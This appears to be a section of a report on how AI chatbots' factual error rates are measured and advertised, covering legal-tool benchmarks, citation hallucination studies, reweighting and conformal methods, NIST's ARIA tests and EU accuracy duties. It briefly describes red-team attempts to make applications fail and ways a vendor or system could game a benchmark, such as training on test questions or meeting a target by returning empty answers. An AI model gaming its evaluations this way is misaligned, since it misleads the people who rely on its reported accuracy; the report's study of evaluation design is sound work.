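Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer products on 200 questions that law firms contributed as typical of everyday practice. On the questions they answered, three specialized legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. With so few questions, these scores are effectively tied. Answers could also lose points for leaving something out, so the remaining 20% or so is not a factual error rate. Lawyers working without AI scored lower overall than every product, partly because their answers were shorter.

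Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tested products only with the vendors' consent and let vendors withdraw before publication. A vendor that expects a poor result has an incentive not to take part, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

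In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The documents averaged about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, a 6.57% rate would put at least one hallucinated citation in about half of such documents. This measure ignores real cases that don't support the argument, so it is much closer than the Stanford measure to what LexisNexis promises to prevent.

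Demir tested that other kind of error directly by giving models a passage from a court opinion and asking which of several statements described the decision in the cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he had replaced the correct statement with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those items.

Those rates apply only when the right answer is missing, which Demir arranged for 31% of the items. A similar problem arises in a legal research tool when its search fails to find the relevant case. If that happened in 5% of queries, a model that then chose a wrong case 38% of the time would add about two percentage points to the tool's error rate, and one that did so 86% of the time would add about four. To use the test result to support a claim about its tool's error rate in use, a vendor would have to measure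 how often the tool's search fails on customers' questions.

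## The three designs compared, and the claims each can support

Most of the tests so far use a fixed list of questions, a user-weighted evaluation or a worst-case search. Each can produce a percentage that could be used in an advertisement, but the percentages support different claims.

| | Fixed list | User-weighted evaluation | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of wrong answers on the list | Error rate averaged over queries in proportion to real use | Highest error rate in a stated set, or the chance of an error within a stated number of attempts |
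| Who can run it | Anyone with access to the system | Whoever has the logs; outsiders need volunteers or public conversations | Anyone with access, but results depend on skill |
| Main cost | Writing the questions and checking the answer key | Fact-checking answers that have no answer key | Skilled testers and many attempts |
| What makes it stale | Changed facts, leaked questions, scores near 100% | New users, new uses, a new model | Fixes for the prompts found, better search methods |
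| How to game it | Train on the questions, or tune abstention to the scoring rule | Leave out difficult customers or pick an easy month | Hire weak testers, or allow few attempts |
| Claim it supports | "Wrong on x% of these questions" | "Wrong in x% of answers to these users in this period" | "These testers obtained an error within k attempts x% of the time" |
| Earlier cases | Nature's article pairs, SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience, Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the HealthBench audit, Full Fact's daily questions, the voting studies, NewsGuard's false claims, the impossible programming requests, the Stanford legal test | Damaged page views on Wikipedia, OpenAI's representative ChatGPT prompts and its replays, WildChat (for its own volunteers), the Korean finance service | The software search for harmful rewordings, forecasts of the riskiest query |

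Some cases don't fit a single column. The trending searches from Washington University, the Oxford medical experiment and OpenAI's flagged conversations all involved real users, but none matched the mix of queries in ordinary use. Pieces and Thomson Reuters published too little about their methods for an outsider to place them in any column.

### When one result converts into another

If a worst-case rate is a true maximum, the user-weighted rate can't exceed it. For example, if no query in a set has an error probability above 5%, the average over that set can't exceed 5%, however often people ask each query. But a search can miss the worst query, so the highest rate it finds doesn't establish an upper limit on the average.

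A user-weighted rate limits how high the error rate can be for a common type of query. If the overall rate is R and a type makes up a share w of all queries, that type's error rate is at most R/w. When the overall rate is 3.3%, a type that makes up half of all queries has an error rate of at most 6.6%. For a type that makes up 1% of queries, the formula gives 330%, so the overall rate doesn't limit that type's error rate.

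A user-weighted rate can also carry over to new users, within limits. Let D be the old query distribution and D′ the new one. If no query is more than ρ times as common in D′ as in D, and the system itself stays the same, then

R(D′) = Σ D′(q) × p(q) ≤ ρ × Σ D(q) × p(q) = ρ × R(D).

With ρ = 1.5, an error rate of 3.3% could rise to at most 5%. The condition must hold for every query, however rare. If the new users ask anything the old ones never asked, ρ is infinite and there is no longer a useful upper limit on the error rate.

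### Reweighting a test by type of query

A benchmark rate converts into an estimate of a user-weighted rate if the tester knows how often people send each type of query. The formula is

R = Σ wₜ × eₜ, summed over all types t,

where wₜ is the type's share of queries in use and eₜ is its measured error rate. Pollsters do the same thing, under the name post-stratification, when their sample contains too many pensioners.

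Imagine an insurance company that wants to buy a chatbot for its customers. The vendor has tested the chatbot on 200 questions of each of three types:

| Type of query | Measured error rate | Share of customers' queries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and contact details | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| What a policy covers | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Calculating a payout | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
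| **Overall** | **12.3% on the test** | **100%** | **6.7% in use** |

The error rate on the test is almost twice the rate customers see, because a third of the test's questions are about payouts. The reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The vendor can measure the error rates and the insurer can count its own queries, so neither has to show the other its data.

Reweighting fails when customers send queries of a type that nobody tested. If 15% of the insurer's queries come with photographs of damaged goods, the three tested types contribute 0.85 × 6.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, to the overall error rate. The queries with photographs could add between 0 and 15 points, so the overall rate is between 5.7% and 20.7%. An insurer that still reports 6.7% assumes that the chatbot's error rate on queries with photographs is the same as its average rate on the tested types.

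It also fails when the queries within a type are harder in use than in the test. Suppose 80% of the vendor's policy questions were simple, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% involved exclusion clauses, with an error rate of 30%. These average to the 10% in the table. But people tend to write in when a policy confuses them, and perhaps half of the customers' policy questions involve exclusions. The error rate for policy questions would then be 17.5%, and the overall rate 9.0%, even though the insurer had counted all three types correctly.

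Splitting the policy questions into two types would fix this, but each sample would be smaller. The vendor's test had only 40 questions about exclusions, which gives a margin of error of 14 points.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives a formula for a "deployment-weighted" score that requires every kind of query that occurs in use to occur in the test as well, and results within each kind to follow the same pattern in both. Some researchers try to avoid choosing the kinds by hand. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how much more common each programming prompt is in a new set than in an old one, then reweights the old results to predict the new score. The prediction's accuracy depends on those estimates, and reweighting cannot account for prompts unlike any in the old set.

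Another option is to group questions by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test prompts in the styles of different people and kept the rewrites that preserved the meaning. Hard questions were more likely to drop out, so the paper grouped the questions by how well models did on them and restored the original mix of difficulty. This works for a benchmark, where the original mix is known. It is much less practical for users' queries, because nobody knows how difficult a query is for the models until someone grades the answers.

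The weights can greatly change the results. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) describes a cheaper test of whether language models can spot money laundering. It keeps every illicit transaction from a large data set but only some of the legitimate ones. Of the transactions that the model GPT-OSS-20B flagged in one such reduced set, 32.8% were illicit. When the results were weighted to represent the full data set, that share fell to 0.118%. This is slightly worse than flagging transactions at random, since 0.123% of all transactions were illicit. Reweighting also changed which model came first, though the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking.

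### Choosing the error rate in advance

A developer can also pick a target error rate and delete doubtful statements from the answers until they meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a mathematical guarantee. Their method has five steps:

1. People check every statement in a set of n sample answers, called the calibration set.
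2. The system gives each statement a confidence score. In the most successful version, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score depends on how many of those answers support the statement.
3. For each sample answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off score that leaves only true statements.
4. The developer sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target error rate.
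5. From then on, the system deletes every statement that scores below this cut-off before the user sees the answer.

With 50 sample answers and a target error rate of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. If the next query comes from the same source as the other 50, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or 80.4%. So at least 80% of answers will contain no false statement, however good or bad the model is.

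The drawback of this method is that it shortens answers. Mohri and Hashimoto tried it on GPT-4's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The share of biographies without a false statement rose from about 30% to 80%, but the method deleted about half of the statements. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of answers without a false statement rose from 78% to 93%, and the method deleted about a quarter of the statements. It deleted every statement in one biography of a Colombian high jumper, so the user would have seen only advice to try a search engine.

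The target can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). A company that wanted to promise an error in at most one answer in 100,000 would need a calibration set of at least 99,999 answers, so this method also needs a huge sample to support a claim like Pieces'. The guarantee is also an average, so, as Mohri and Hashimoto point out, one group of users could see far more errors than the target if another group sees fewer.

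The guarantee lapses when the queries change, because step 4 assumes that a new query is no different from the calibration queries. If users start asking about more obscure people, their queries will tend to need higher cut-offs. The limit on shifted queries applies here too, so if no query becomes more than ρ times as common, the error rate is at most ρ × α. *COFT* (2026), which uses a related method to make models' reasoning fairer, tested this limit with a target of 10%. On prompts about new topics, with an estimated ρ of 1.4, the limit was 14% and the measured rate was 13%. At the same target, a tenfold increase in some type of query would raise the limit to 100%.

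A new model can also break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off with statements written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true statements with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false statements to the calibration set brought it back up, but many more answers came out empty. Empty answers count as correct, so a system can meet its target partly by returning them.

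A developer who draws the calibration set at random from recent traffic can make a user-weighted claim as long as the traffic and the model stay much the same. If the calibration set is a benchmark, the guarantee covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

### Weighting errors by harm

All the rates so far treat a wrong film date and a wrong dose of medicine as one error each. In the glossary of its report on a pilot evaluation called ARIA, NIST (2025) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. To apply this to errors, one multiplies each type's contribution by a weight hₜ for the harm that an error of that type does:

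expected harm = Σ wₜ × eₜ × hₜ.

This can reverse the ranking of two systems:

| | Share of queries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on general questions | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Errors on doses of medicine | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Harm per 100 queries, if a wrong dose counts 50 times as much | | 26.9 | 6.3 |

System A makes fewer errors, but System B does less than a quarter of the harm.

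The weight of 50 is made up, but the exact weight often doesn't matter. Per 100 queries, B makes 1.9 more errors than A on general questions and 0.45 fewer on doses. B is therefore the better choice if a wrong dose is more than about four times (1.9/0.45) as bad as a wrong answer to a general question, and few people would dispute that it is. When the break-even weight is closer to the range where reasonable people disagree, a developer can publish the error rate for each type of question and let buyers choose their own weights.

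The harm errors cause is harder to estimate than their frequency, because it depends on what people do with the answer. For example, an answer that gives the wrong dose does no harm to someone who checks the packet first.

### Three kinds of test on the same applications

Testers seldom apply several designs to one system. NIST did so in ARIA, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe. Five organizations submitted seven applications built for three tasks: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. NIST tested them at three levels:

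- In model testing, the application received a script of three to eight prompts, depending on the task. This is a very short fixed list.
- In red teaming, people tried to make it fail, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. This resembles a worst-case search.
- In field testing, people used it to plan a meal or a trip of their own choosing. This comes closest to ordinary use, although the testers weren't a random sample of users.

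There were 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, according to Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*. Experts annotated the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more problems, and published them for one application per task:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
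|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst at a different level. Scripted tests found fewer problems than the other two levels in the travel planner and the TV guide, but far more in the meal planner, so no fixed correction could turn a scripted score into a field score. The TV guide did worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it, so an average over attackers is not an upper limit on the problems ordinary users will have.

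Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's results. The field testers may have missed problems that experts noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. Missed problems can't be the whole explanation, because experts also annotated the field conversations and scored them at 3.56, worse than the testers' 2.03 but far better than the 6.30 for the script. The script had only eight prompts for this task, so chance may have played a large part.

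These scores count things like unnatural dialogue and superfluous information as well as factual errors, so they are not factual error rates. They also can't be used to rank the applications, because each had a different task and NIST has not yet worked out how uncertain the scores are. The overall score depends on how the three levels are combined. NIST used the highest, which gives the meal planner 6.30, whereas the mean would give 4.16.

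### What the EU and NIST ask for

Sellers in the European Union will eventually have to declare the accuracy of AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. *Article 13* specifies the level at which the provider has tested and validated the system "and which can be expected".

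Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, they take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, for high-risk uses such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they take effect on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. An ordinary chatbot or search summary generally isn't high-risk, so the duties wouldn't apply to most of the products discussed so far.

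Article 15 doesn't prescribe a metric. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so a provider could presumably declare a benchmark rate. But the accuracy a buyer can expect is closer to a user-weighted rate for that buyer's queries. To meet the wording of Article 13 with a benchmark, a provider would at least need to show that the questions resemble the intended use, or publish error rates by question type so that buyers can reweight them.

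American guidance is voluntary. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices for running benchmarks. Its separate guidance on statistics advises testers to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, disclose their assumptions, and use a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They were more likely to alternate between right and wrong answers to the same question when judging arguments, so repeating each question would improve the precision of that score more.

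In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations. The practices don't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, so a company could follow all of them and still advertise a benchmark rate as though it described everyday use.

### Writing a claim that others can check

For someone else to check a deployment claim, it needs nine parts:

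- the product version and settings, including whether the tester used the app or the developer interface
- the query population, meaning the list, the users or the set of permitted prompts
- the unit, such as a statement, an answer or a tester
- the definition of an error
- the grader, and preferably how often the grader is wrong
- the treatment of abstentions
- the interval around the result
- the attempt budget, even if it is a single answer per query
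- the date

The interface belongs on the list because it can change the result. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that models scored higher on average through the developer interface than in the chatbots people use, though the gap varied widely between systems and tests.

The following examples concern an imaginary product, Chatbot X. "Chatbot X is 95% accurate" is a loose benchmark claim. A checkable version would be:

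> In November 2026 we asked Chatbot X 4.1 each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified once, using its web app with default settings and search on. It gave 50 answers that contradicted the answer key (5.0%; 95% interval for similar questions, 3.6% to 6.4%). It abstained on another 30, which we count in the total but not as errors. An AI model graded the answers, and two people checked all its verdicts.

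The rewriting shows that the advertisement mistakenly counted abstentions as correct answers. Chatbot X answered 920 questions correctly, so its accuracy was 92%.

"Fewer than 4% of our answers contain mistakes" is a user-weighted claim. It could become:

> We randomly sampled 5,000 answers that Chatbot X 4.1 gave in its English-language web app in November 2026, under each user's chosen settings. Of these, 165 contained at least one false factual statement (3.3%; 95% interval, 2.8% to 3.8%). Two fact-checkers graded every answer, and a third settled disagreements. We graded only the answer the user first received. Abstentions made up 4% of the sample and count as answers without errors. The sample leaves out business customers and people who don't share their data.

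A hospital that reads this will know that the 3.3% doesn't cover customers like itself.

"Chatbot X doesn't spread election misinformation" is a worst-case claim, since a single counterexample would refute it. A company could replace it with this:

> In November 2026 we hired 20 journalists and gave each 100 attempts to make Chatbot X 4.1 state as fact any of 50 listed falsehoods about voting in the US. They used the web app with default settings and could read each answer before trying again. Four journalists succeeded within 10 attempts (20%; 95% interval, 6% to 44%) and 15 within 100 (75%; 51% to 91%). We counted refusals as failed attempts. Two fact-checkers confirmed each success.

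The intervals are wide because the unit is the journalist, and there were only 20.
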